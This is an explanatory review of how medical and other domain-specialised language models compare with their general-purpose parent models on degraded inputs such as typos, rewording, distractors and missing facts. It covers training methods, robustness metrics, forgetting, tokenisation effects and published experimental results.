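# Robustness of domain-specialised and general-purpose language models to degraded inputs

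## What is compared and how robustness is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train general-purpose models, which include most of the familiar ones, for use across many subjects. They make a specialised model by further training a general-purpose one on the texts or tasks of a single field, such as medicine, law or software. Developers usually test both kinds on clean exam questions, but the text a model receives in daily use often contains typing errors, clumsy phrasing, irrelevant detail and scanning mistakes, and sometimes lacks the one fact that would settle the answer. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving good answers when its input gets worse in these ways.

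Extra training in a field could raise or lower a model's robustness, and only experiments can show which. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine and may not apply to legal or coding models.

### How developers make a specialised model

Every model begins with pretraining. The model works through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it minimises

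loss = −Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1).

The Allen Institute for AI and its partners publish the data and intermediate versions of their Olmo models, so the scale of their training is easy to see. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This was followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more to train the model to handle long documents.

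At this point, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning then trains it on pairs of responses to the same request, one rated higher than the other, so that it learns to favour the better one. The Olmo team adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for those that a program verifies as correct, such as the result of a sum.

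Field-specific material can enter at any of these stages. Continued pretraining, also called domain-adaptive pretraining, repeats the next-token training on a smaller body of text from one field. The method can also be applied outside medicine. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, mentions research papers and textual descriptions of atoms as suitable material. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a medical example, GatorTronLlama, in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on 282 billion tokens of PubMed literature, clinical guidelines and de-identified notes from the University of Florida's health system.

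Field-specific instruction tuning takes fewer resources than continued pretraining. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) describes Aloe Beta, a family of healthcare models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The team skipped continued pretraining and trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on about two million examples of requests and responses. About 1.2 million came from public medical datasets, and the team generated another 420,000 medical examples with language models. They included the remaining 400,000, which were non-medical, to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on only one kind of material.

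Aloe Beta is also the example of preference tuning. It was trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without training a separate model to score responses. About 103,000 of the response pairs were medical, and GPT-4 judged which answer in each was better. Other pairs concerned general preferences and safety.

Merging needs no further training. Two models with the same architecture have the same list of parameters, so a developer can average them number by number:

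merged = (1 − α) × clinical model + α × instruction-tuned model.

The result is the clinical model at α = 0 and the instruction-tuned one at α = 1. Lyu and colleagues merged GatorTronLlama with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in this way, varying α in steps of 0.1, hoping to combine the first model's clinical knowledge with the second's ability to follow instructions. They also tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of parameters and so better preserves their overall magnitude. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used spherical interpolation to merge models with their own earlier versions. They continued pretraining instruction-tuned Qwen models on German medical text, then merged each result back into the model it came from.

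Newer medical models rely on reinforcement learning and on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a stronger "teacher". *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the best-known case, Google's MedGemma. Its 27-billion-parameter text model was post-trained with the recipe of the general-purpose Gemma 3, plus medical data, but had no medical pretraining. The four-billion-parameter version, which also reads images, had continued pretraining on medical images too. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra teachers for the successor model, trained on particular image types such as CT scans.

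*KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes a single model distilled from several specialists, each trained from Gemma-4-31B-IT for a different kind of medical task. The training data includes simulated consultations with poor input, in which the user leaves out relevant facts or starts from a mistaken premise. These are paired with responses meant to point out the problem and ask about it.

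Models called "medical" can be trained very differently. GatorTronLlama was trained on a large volume of hospital notes and has had no instruction tuning. MedGemma 27B has had instruction tuning but comparatively little training on hospital notes. If either model performed poorly on a garbled question, it would be rash to blame "medical training" without considering which kind it had.

### Four kinds of degraded input

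One example is a sentence from a children's ward, "A six-year-old girl weighing 20 kg needs ceftriaxone at 50 mg per kg." The question is how much of this antibiotic to give, and the answer is 1,000 mg.

| Kind of degradation | The sentence afterwards | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | "A six-yaer-old gril weihging 20 kg neeeds ceftriaxnoe at 50 mg perkg." | 1,000 mg |
| Rewording | "Ceftriaxone, 50 mg/kg, for a girl of six; her weight is 20 kg." | 1,000 mg |
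| Distractor | "A six-year-old girl weighing 20 kg, whose twin brother weighs 26 kg, needs ceftriaxone at 50 mg per kg." | 1,000 mg |
| Missing information | "A six-year-old girl needs ceftriaxone at 50 mg per kg." | Ask for her weight |

Surface noise, rewording and distractors leave every necessary fact in place, so the right answer stays the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) make this a rule in *Brittlebench*: a change preserves meaning if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information that the question needs. They had a language model check samples of every type of change, and three experts check the types most likely to break the rule, such as typos and deleted words. A typo in "ceftriaxone" meets the rule, but a scanning error that turns 20 kg into 26 kg breaks it, because the sentence now describes a heavier child and no reader could recover the right dose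 from it. A test that counted the resulting wrong answer as a robustness failure would attribute the scanner's error to the model.

Missing information is a different kind of problem, because without the weight the sentence no longer determines a dose. The best response may then be abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by saying what is missing. Not every deletion matters, though. If "six-year-old" is deleted instead, the dose is still 1,000 mg. Even when the weight is missing, a model with some paediatric knowledge could fill the gap, since six-year-olds often weigh about 20 kg, and its answer of 1,000 mg would match the original answer key. That answer would be right for this girl, but the same reasoning gives the wrong dose for a small or heavy six-year-old, and nothing in the input would reveal the error. Researchers testing the effect of missing information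 therefore have to establish that the deleted fact was needed and decide in advance whether a plausible guess counts as a success.

Some published tests fit none of the four kinds neatly. In *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026) shuffle the options of multiple-choice questions and replace their letters, which is close to surface noise. In another test, they replace the correct option with "None of the others". This leaves the patient's facts intact but changes the expected answer, so the test measures whether a model will reject every other option more than how well it tolerates a poor input. They also have each model summarise or paraphrase the question and then answer from its own version. A bad rewrite damages the model's input, so the final score reflects both rewriting errors and answering errors.

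### Measuring the loss

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Let C be its accuracy on clean questions and D its accuracy on the same questions after degradation, with the same answers counting as correct. Then:

- accuracy under degradation = D
- accuracy drop = C − D
- share of accuracy retained = D / C

Comparing a specialised model (s) with the parent model (p), the general-purpose model from which its developers made it, takes one more quantity:

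- excess drop = (Cₛ − Dₛ) − (Cₚ − Dₚ)

A positive excess drop means that the specialised model lost more than its parent did.

These measures can rank the models differently, for example when model A's score falls from 80% to 60% and model B's from 65% to 55%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean questions | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy under degradation | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 10 points |
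| Share retained | 75% | 85% |
| Share retained above chance | 64% | 75% |

B's accuracy drops half as much as A's and B keeps a larger share of its original accuracy, so noise disturbs it less. But A's accuracy on the degraded questions is still five points higher, which makes A the better choice for a clinic full of badly typed notes.

The last row allows for guessing. On a question with four options, blind choice is right 25% of the time, and no amount of noise should push a model far below that. Measuring only the part above chance gives

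share retained above chance = (D − 25%) / (C − 25%),

which is 35/55, or 64%, for A and 30/40, or 75%, for B. Both shares fall, since some of the apparent resilience was only the guessing floor, and B stays ahead. An extreme case shows why the floor matters. A program that always picks the first option, on a test with the answers spread evenly, scores 25% on clean and degraded questions alike. Its drop is zero, it retains 100% of its accuracy, and it is useless.

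If B were a specialised version of A, its excess drop would be 10 − 20 = −10 points. The excess drop also equals (Cₛ − Cₚ) − (Dₛ − Dₚ), the specialised model's lead on clean questions minus its lead on degraded ones. B trails A by 15 points on clean input and by 5 on degraded input. A specialised model can therefore have a negative excess drop and still be worse on both kinds of input, so a negative value is not in itself a reason to recommend the model.

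Some studies of training use a ratio that resembles the share retained. Doll and colleagues, for example, divide an adapted model's accuracy by the original model's accuracy on the same clean questions. This ratio measures how much the extra training improved accuracy, not how robust the model is.

Two models with the same drop may also behave quite differently from question to question. One that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has a drop of zero, though twenty of its answers changed. To catch this, Romanou and colleagues score each question under many versions and split the variance of the scores (1 for right, 0 for wrong) in two:

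total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The first part reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The second reflects answers that flip when only the wording or spelling changes. A question that a model gets right in half its versions contributes 0.25, and one that it always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing. Because they ran each version once, the second part also includes random variation in the model's output, so it is an upper limit on the effect of these changes. Their "drop" is the largest one within a group of perturbations. It will usually exceed an average over the same group, so the two do not belong in the same column of a table.

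Measured robustness also depends on how answers are graded. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues ask for a single letter and mark anything else as wrong, including the right letter followed by a full stop. A specialised model that has lost the ability to follow instructions would score poorly under this rule even on clean questions. Because its score was already low, it might then drop only slightly on degraded questions, making the model look robust.

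These formulas suit questions with missing information only if the answer key is changed. Under the original key, a model that guesses scores higher than one that asks for the missing information. The test must count abstention as correct when the input lacks a necessary fact. It also needs complete questions on which abstention is wrong, because otherwise a model that always declines to answer would get the top score. Some studies measure uncertainty in more detail, using calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) or conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of one.

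### Why the comparison should be with the parent model

Suppose a medical model loses 10 points to typos and an unrelated general-purpose model loses 20. Medical training could account for the gap, but so could any differences in size, architecture, pretraining data, release date or instruction tuning.

A matched pair is a specialised model and its parent, which share an architecture and size, so comparing them removes most differences other than the extra training. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared medical and general models in such pairs, partly because earlier work had tested medical models against models with different architectures, such as Clinical Camel 70B against GPT-4. Their main measure is each model's accuracy, but they also subtract the parent's accuracy from the medical model's on the same questions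 to see how much the medical training added. The excess drop is this difference on clean questions minus the difference on degraded ones, so a weakness that both models share to the same extent cancels out.

It can be hard to identify the right parent model for a comparison. GatorTronLlama was trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it differs from Meta's instruction-tuned version both in having clinical pretraining and in lacking Meta's instruction tuning. Aloe Beta also started from base models, but its developers later merged in the official instruction-tuned releases, so it has something like two parents. The Marmoka models of Domingo-Aldama and colleagues have a clearer parent because their training began from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

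Even a clean pair measures the effect of all the extra training, not only of the field knowledge it adds. Marmoka's training included 1.4 million general-domain instructions for the English version, and any extra training might disrupt a model. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) controls for the second problem by testing, alongside each model adapted to the relevant field, one adapted to an irrelevant field, such as product reviews for biomedical tasks or computer science for news. If both adapted models changed in the same way, the subject matter could not be the reason. Without this third model, a pair cannot rule out that any extra training would have had the same effect.

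Prompts need similar care, because wording that suits a parent model may not suit its specialised version. Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples for each model, and chose the one that scored best on a separate set of questions. In a robustness test, the chosen prompt would then have to be the same for clean and degraded input. Otherwise, the measured drop in performance would include the effect of changing the prompt.

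Chance also affects these measurements. MedQA, a common test drawn from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 questions, so an accuracy near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. An excess drop combines four accuracies. If these were independent, its margin would be about 5.4 points, as large as many effects researchers might want to detect. The margin is usually narrower because both models answer the same questions. Jeong and colleagues make use of this overlap by drawing 10,000 random resamples of the questions and recomputing the difference between the two models each time. The same procedure works for an excess drop if each resample keeps all four results for a question together.

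## Why specialised training could help or harm when input is poor

Knowing a subject helps people read damaged text. A nurse on a heart ward can often work out a garbled word in a patient's notes from what such notes usually contain. Extra training on medical text might give a language model the same advantage, but it might also weaken the general language skills the model needs to make sense of damaged text. There is some evidence on the individual steps of both arguments, though little of it comes from specialised models reading damaged text.

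### The case for help

A domain prior is the set of expectations about a field that a model brings to an input before reading it. Bayes' rule describes how such expectations should combine with the text. If a passage has two possible readings, X and Y, then

posterior odds of X = prior odds of X × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how strongly one favours X over Y before looking at the surrounding text. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that text if X is right, divided by its probability if Y is right. The posterior odds are how strongly one favours X over Y after taking the text into account.

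The abbreviation MS can stand for mitral stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) or multiple sclerosis (a disease of the nervous system). A general-purpose model might start with even odds between the two, while a model specialised on cardiology notes might start at 4 to 1 for mitral stenosis. The other words in a clean note might favour the correct meaning by 50 to 1, but those in a badly typed note might favour it by only 2 to 1.

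If X is true and the note is damaged, the general-purpose model's odds for X are 1 × 2, or 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The specialised model's odds are 4 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If Y is true instead, the likelihood ratio for X is 1/2. The general-purpose model then gives Y a probability of 0.67, but the specialised model's odds are 4 × 1/2, still 2 to 1 for X, so it gives Y a probability of only 0.33.

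| True reading | Note | Probability of the true reading, general-purpose model | Probability of the true reading, specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (mitral stenosis) | Damaged | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Y (multiple sclerosis) | Damaged | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| X (mitral stenosis) | Clean | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Y (multiple sclerosis) | Clean | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The specialised model starts with odds of 4 to 1 against Y, but with clean text it still reaches a probability of 0.93 for Y. When the text is damaged, the same prior determines the answer. A domain prior should therefore matter most when the evidence is weak, and it should help only where the cases resemble the training field.

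With the same numbers, a clue worth 2 to 1 points to the right reading two times in three, so the general-purpose model, which follows the clue, is right 67% of the time. The specialised model picks X whatever the damaged note contains, because even a clue for Y leaves its odds at 2 to 1 in favour of X, down from 4 to 1. Its accuracy is therefore the share of cases in which X is true. It is 13 points more accurate than the general-purpose model in a cardiology clinic where that share is 80%, and 17 points less accurate on a mixed ward where the share is 50%. Both models are right 98% of the time on clean notes, so the excess drop is −13 points in the clinic and +17 on the ward. Two robustness tests could therefore give opposite results for the same two models, depending on where the questions came from.

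In the ward case, the specialised model would also assign its chosen answer an average probability of 78% across the damaged notes, although it would be right only half the time. Nothing in its input would indicate this mismatch.

Matching the training field also requires more than a shared subject such as medicine. Medical journals contain many case reports, which doctors tend to write about unusual patients. The predictions of a model trained on those journals may therefore fit a family doctor's routine appointments rather badly.

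This account idealises what a language model does. Next-token training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, which produces something like a prior, but the model doesn't store that prior separately and multiply it by a likelihood ratio. Specialised training could also change how much information the model gets from the text. A model that has learned that mitral stenosis causes a diastolic murmur might get more from "diastlic murmr" than its parent does, which would raise the likelihood ratio and help under either reading. Specialised training might instead do harm by lowering the ratio. If it left the model unable to use the damaged clue at all, the ratio would be 1, and the model would give X a probability of 0.80 no matter what the note contained.

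### Forgetting

During continued pretraining, the loss function covers only the new text. Training adjusts the same parameters that store the model's older abilities, and the loss does not penalise damage to those abilities unless the developer mixes in general material.

Doll and colleagues checked for such damage in the eight Qwen models they trained on German medical text. After continued pretraining, seven of the eight did worse on a German translation of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Qwen3 4B, for instance, fell from 71.2% to 57.9%. However, all eight improved on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The training text was German as well as medical, which may have helped with any test in German. The maths losses are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. The models may have become less consistent at working through a problem and giving the result in the expected form.

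Because gains and losses cancel out in an average score, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted individual questions:

- forgetting = share of questions answered correctly before training and wrongly after
- backward transfer = share answered wrongly before and correctly after

They also subtracted an estimate of the changes due to guessing, which can be large. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions would show 25% "forgetting" even though no knowledge was lost.

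Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba specialised by continued pretraining, with the general models they came from. Forgetting was low to moderate across most kinds of knowledge, and greater in the maths models. Gains outside the specialised field were small. The errors are more worrying for anyone with messy input. When asked in an ordinary chat format who was president of the United States, a coding model might answer and then continue into computer code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the models had kept at least some of the knowledge, but it had become harder to elicit. Some medical models also fail to answer in the requested format.

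Instruction tuning can harm a model even when the dataset is small. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical material and measured the effect on their general abilities. The instruction-tuning set had only 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field. In a controlled comparison on matched data, instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% from their original level, and preference tuning lowered them by 2.7%. Among the legal versions, instruction tuning lowered instruction-following scores by 13.5% for the Llama models and by 2% to 3% for Qwen and Gemma. Preference tuning afterwards reduced Llama's loss to 1.7%.

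Thede and colleagues also found large losses in what they call robustness, which includes performance in other languages, commonsense tests and answers to reworded questions. The largest losses were in other languages, where the Llama models lost up to 29.4% after legal instruction tuning. Commonsense tests came next, with a loss of 6.3% for Llama. Answers to reworded questions, the study's closest equivalent to degraded input, were not among the worst affected. The multilingual results also show that a standard English test can miss large losses. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a test of general knowledge but lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests.

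To test whether the legal subject matter caused the forgetting, Thede and colleagues repeated the training on medium-sized models with an equal amount of general-purpose data instead of legal data. *Don't Stop Pretraining* used data from irrelevant fields as a similar control. General data was not consistently better. Maths and reasoning declined slightly more with it, while tolerance of reworded prompts declined less. Much of the forgetting in a specialised model would therefore have followed from any further training of the same kind, although the one result that bears directly on poor input, tolerance of reworded prompts, favours general data.

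The studies also differ on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that they forgot somewhat less after continued pretraining in a field, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters. The training methods differed, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't justify assuming that a larger model will prevent forgetting.

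Merging is just as disputed. When Doll and colleagues merged each medical model back into its parent, six of the eight scored higher in maths than their original parents, and Qwen3 4B recovered to 72.2%. Harmon and colleagues found merging unreliable across the training methods they examined. In Thede and colleagues' legal experiments, merging reduced forgetting but also reversed some of the legal improvement. One plausible explanation is that merging works well when the parent's lost skill and the new field knowledge depend on different parameters, and badly when they depend on the same ones. Another remedy is replay, which mixes general pretraining text into the new training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes a result by Kotha and Liang (2026) in which replay prevented the loss of general knowledge and also improved performance on the target task.

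These tests used mostly clean questions, so they do not directly measure robustness. Losing a skill equally on clean and damaged input does not add to the excess drop. Forgetting makes a specialised model less robust only if the lost skill matters more when the input is poor. Two such skills are the general feel for language needed to recover a missing or mangled word from the rest of a sentence, and the ability to follow an instruction such as "correct obvious typing errors before answering". Fine-tuning on facts that a model did not already know may also make it more likely to guess, which would matter most when a fact is missing from the input.

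### Clean training text and broken words

A model trained on web text can learn to treat "recieve" and "receive" alike because they appear in the same contexts. Editors remove most such errors from journal articles and textbooks. A model whose final stage of training uses edited text encounters few misspellings during that stage and may lose some of its earlier ability to handle them.

*Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors* (2020) reports that programs for restoring missing spaces tended to split misspelled words in two when they had been trained on text without spelling errors, because no familiar word began with the letters read so far. One program turned "unwnted pregnancies" into "unw nted pregnancies".

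How far the argument applies to medical models depends on their training text. It fits a model trained on published research, but it fits GatorTronLlama less well because its training text includes hospital notes, which staff write in a hurry, with many typos and private abbreviations. Doll and colleagues took their German medical text from web pages, which are somewhere in between.

Misspellings also affect the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed list, which developers compile largely by frequency. A common word has its own token, while the tokeniser splits a rare word into several shorter ones. One wrong letter can turn a common word into a rare string. The model then receives tokens that appeared mainly inside other words in its training data, and has to infer the intended word from context.

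Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, show a real split. They inserted an invisible character after every visible one, as a way of stopping exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. The word "the", normally a single token, became six:

t · ? · h · ? · e · ?

Each question mark stands for an invisible character. Ordinary typists don't make this error, but it breaks up words as a typo does, and far more thoroughly.

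Zhuo and colleagues also gave models undamaged maths problems with every character as its own token, to separate the effect of the splitting from that of the added characters.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, one token per character | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |
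| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |

Large models can evidently read text letter by letter, so the tokeniser argument is much weaker for them. Tokenisation remains a concern for small models. Many open medical models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and Llama 3.1 8B, on which several are based, lost 13 points.

Misleading tokens can reduce a model's accuracy more than short ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" after each character instead of an invisible character, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell to 3.2%, lower than with two inserted letters per character. The tokeniser had joined the extra letters to their neighbours to form unrelated tokens. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared. A typo that produces the tokens of a different word might therefore do more harm than one that produces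 gibberish.

Medical vocabulary ought to be especially exposed, since it consists largely of long compounds built from Greek and Latin parts, and tokenisers often split even correctly spelled terms in the wrong places. *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?* (2024) reports that common medical terms are split arbitrarily and inconsistently, because tokenisers split words statistically rather than by their meaningful parts. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) nevertheless concluded that biomedical pretraining copes well with badly placed splits, after testing BioVocabBERT, a model whose tokeniser keeps parts such as "nephro" intact.

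That result is reassuring only for correctly spelled terms. The same awkward pieces of "nephrology" appear thousands of times in training data, so a model can learn what they mean together, but the pieces of a particular misspelling may never appear. Direct measurements of how the tokenisation of misspelled medical terms affects a model are hard to find, so this part of the argument relies on evidence from general text.

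A specialised model usually keeps its parent's tokeniser, in which case both models in a matched pair receive the same tokens. The tokeniser alone then can't make the specialised model less robust. It could contribute only if training on thousands of correctly spelled drug names strengthened the model's response to their usual tokens but not to the unusual tokens that misspellings produce.

### What damaged text does inside a model

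Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. If typos push these numbers into ranges that training rarely produced, the later layers have to work with something unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for such a shift using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of entries, called features, in a large dictionary:

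z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Here x is the activation, z lists how strongly each feature is active, D is the dictionary and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. Normal text should need few features, while text unfamiliar to the model should need more, produce a less accurate reconstruction, or both.

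For full control, the researchers first trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories that should contain no typos. They used one token per character so that the tokeniser could not affect the result. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. So typos can disturb a model's internal processing even when they don't change how the tokeniser divides the text. This small model is an extreme case of the clean-text argument, though, because a medical model starts from a parent model that was trained on text with many typos.

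Suresh and colleagues saw the same expansion in Llama 3.1 8B. With typos in 5% of the words, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano's from 91.3% to 86.5%.

These drops look too steep to be explained by a few typos alone. GPT-4o mini lost seven points at a typo rate of 5% and only six more when the rate rose to 75%. The models may have seen some of the questions before, so that any change to the exact wording disrupted recall. The effect was similar but weaker on a version of the test designed to exclude memorised questions, so memorisation may account for part of the loss. It is also unclear whether the extra features cause the errors or just accompany them.

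One experiment did intervene on the activations. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on passages transcribed by speech-recognition software, to bring its activations closer to those for the clean versions. Accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Most of the benefit was therefore general improvement at the task, and the gap between clean and transcribed passages shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6.

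A model may still answer correctly despite unfamiliar activations if it recovers the meaning in later layers or in its written reasoning. Zhuo and colleagues studied both routes using maths problems with one invisible character after each visible one. Qwen3-30B, answering without its extended reasoning mode, wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67% of its responses. The final answer was correct 93% of the time when the cleaned version was correct, 28% when it contained errors, and 33% when the model skipped the rewriting. An instruction to remove the noise raised overall accuracy from 43% to 66%, and a worked example raised it to 79%.

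Llama 3.1 70B rewrote the problem in only 5% of its responses, so this behaviour varies between models and depends on how developers trained them. Extra training in a field could presumably make it less common, especially if the new examples all go straight from a clean question to an answer.

When rewriting the text, Qwen3 produced "the" as one whole token, even when the worked example spelled everything out letter by letter, so it was not simply skipping every other character. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesise that the model recovered the word internally before writing it. In support, they found that some of its attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to draw on, attended mostly to the real characters rather than the inserted ones.

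Longer inputs make noisy text harder to handle, whichever route a model uses. The researchers put background text with no useful information in front of each problem. Without noise, the longest version lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 94% to 93%. With one invisible character after every visible one, it lowered accuracy from 43% to 5%. Clinical records are often long and repetitive, so tests of typos in short exam questions may underestimate how much noise reduces accuracy in such records.

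Fine-tuning can alter the size of the initial disturbance as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, work through the algebra for LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters W alone and learns a small correction ΔW to add to them. Suppose that a typo changes an activation from H to H + ε. The next step of the computation then gives

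(H + ε)(W + ΔW) = HW + HΔW + εW + εΔW.

The term εW is the disturbance that the parent model would have had anyway, and εΔW comes from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model reacts more strongly to the typo than its parent if the two terms point the same way, and less strongly if they point in opposite directions. The algebra doesn't determine which happens in practice, but it suggests that large corrections are riskier. Li and colleagues penalised both large corrections and changes of meaning in individual parts of the output. They report that summaries became more stable under typos, deletions and paraphrases, with little loss of performance on clean text.

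### Training on damaged text

If models are fragile mainly because their training data is clean, adding errors to that data should make them more robust. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, using five coding models of one to seven billion parameters. They report six because they counted CodeLlama 7B twice, at two levels of numerical precision.

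In their main experiment, they made 14 fine-tuned variants of each model. One was trained on about 30,000 clean programming requests with solutions, and the other 13 on versions of the same data with altered wording in the requests. Nine of these versions each used one kind of change, such as typos, swapped letters, synonyms or a different tense. Three each combined the changes at one level (characters, words or sentences), and the last mixed all nine kinds. Further experiments on the amount of altered data brought the total to 33 variants per model. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, in clean and altered form. The table gives averages over the six models, with the mixed training set in the last row.

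| Training | Tasks solved, clean requests | Tasks solved, altered requests | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 19.9 |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuned on altered data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning on altered data reduced the drop by 16.8 points, and fine-tuning on only clean requests from the models' own field reduced it by 15.3. This fits poorly with the view that clean training text makes models fragile.

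The low starting point may have exaggerated the gain. Before fine-tuning, StarCoderBase 1B solved 15.3% of the clean tasks but only 3.4% after changes to the sentences, such as a shift of tense. Changes like that shouldn't make a programming task so much harder. These models had not had this kind of instruction tuning, and the altered prompts may have disrupted the format they relied on as much as the meaning of the task. If so, the clean data mostly taught them to treat the text as a request. A medical model whose parent can already follow instructions would have much less to gain.

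The specific benefit of the altered data was small. It raised scores on altered requests by half a point and lowered them on clean ones by one point. On the mixed test, the difference in robustness between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), which is unsurprising with six models, two of them nearly identical. Across more tests, training with altered characters or words had a significant advantage, but training with altered sentences did not.

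Liu and colleagues measured robustness by the share of its clean score that a model loses on damaged input. That share can shrink because the clean score falls, even if the model does no better on damaged input. Training on character errors cut StarCoderBase 1B's loss on such errors from 33% to 13%, but the share of damaged tasks it solved rose only from 14.3% to 15.6%, while the share of clean tasks it solved fell from 21.3% to 17.9%. More than half of the apparent gain in robustness came from the lower clean score.

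Training sets in which 50% to 70% of the requests were altered gave the best balance, but results varied widely between models. CodeLlama 7B benefited most from the mixed errors, solving 29.3% of altered tasks instead of 25.4%, though its score on clean tasks fell by 2.4 points. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, scored 1.5 points lower on clean tasks and 2.8 points lower on altered ones when trained on altered data instead of clean data.

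## Medical models tested against the general models they came from

A medical model can handle poor inputs better than its general-purpose parent only if it has something the parent lacks. The obvious candidate is extra medical knowledge, which should also improve its answers to clean questions. Most careful comparisons between medical models and their parents use clean questions.

### Clean exam questions

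Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built on (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral), using 13 sets of exam-style questions. The medical models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model used its own best prompt. The researchers counted a win for the medical model if the whole 95% interval for the difference in accuracy lay above zero, a loss if it all lay below zero, and a tie otherwise.

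With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won an average of 12.1% of the time, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Across all seven models, the 89 individual comparisons produced 11 wins, 44 ties and 34 losses. Only BioMistral 7B outperformed its parent both with and without worked examples, and neither of those two models scored well. All seven medical models date from 2023 or 2024, so the result describes older models, but it contradicted what many of their developers had claimed.

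Part of the disagreement came from prompts, because developers often gave every model the same one. An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), isolates this effect for Clinical Camel 70B, a medical version of Llama 2 70B. With three worked examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical Camel beat Llama 2 on none of 11 question sets and lost on four. When both models got the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, it won on six and lost on none. On one question set, the two models' chosen prompts differed mainly in punctuation, apart from the worked examples. Clinical Camel did best with asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, and Llama 2 with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it.

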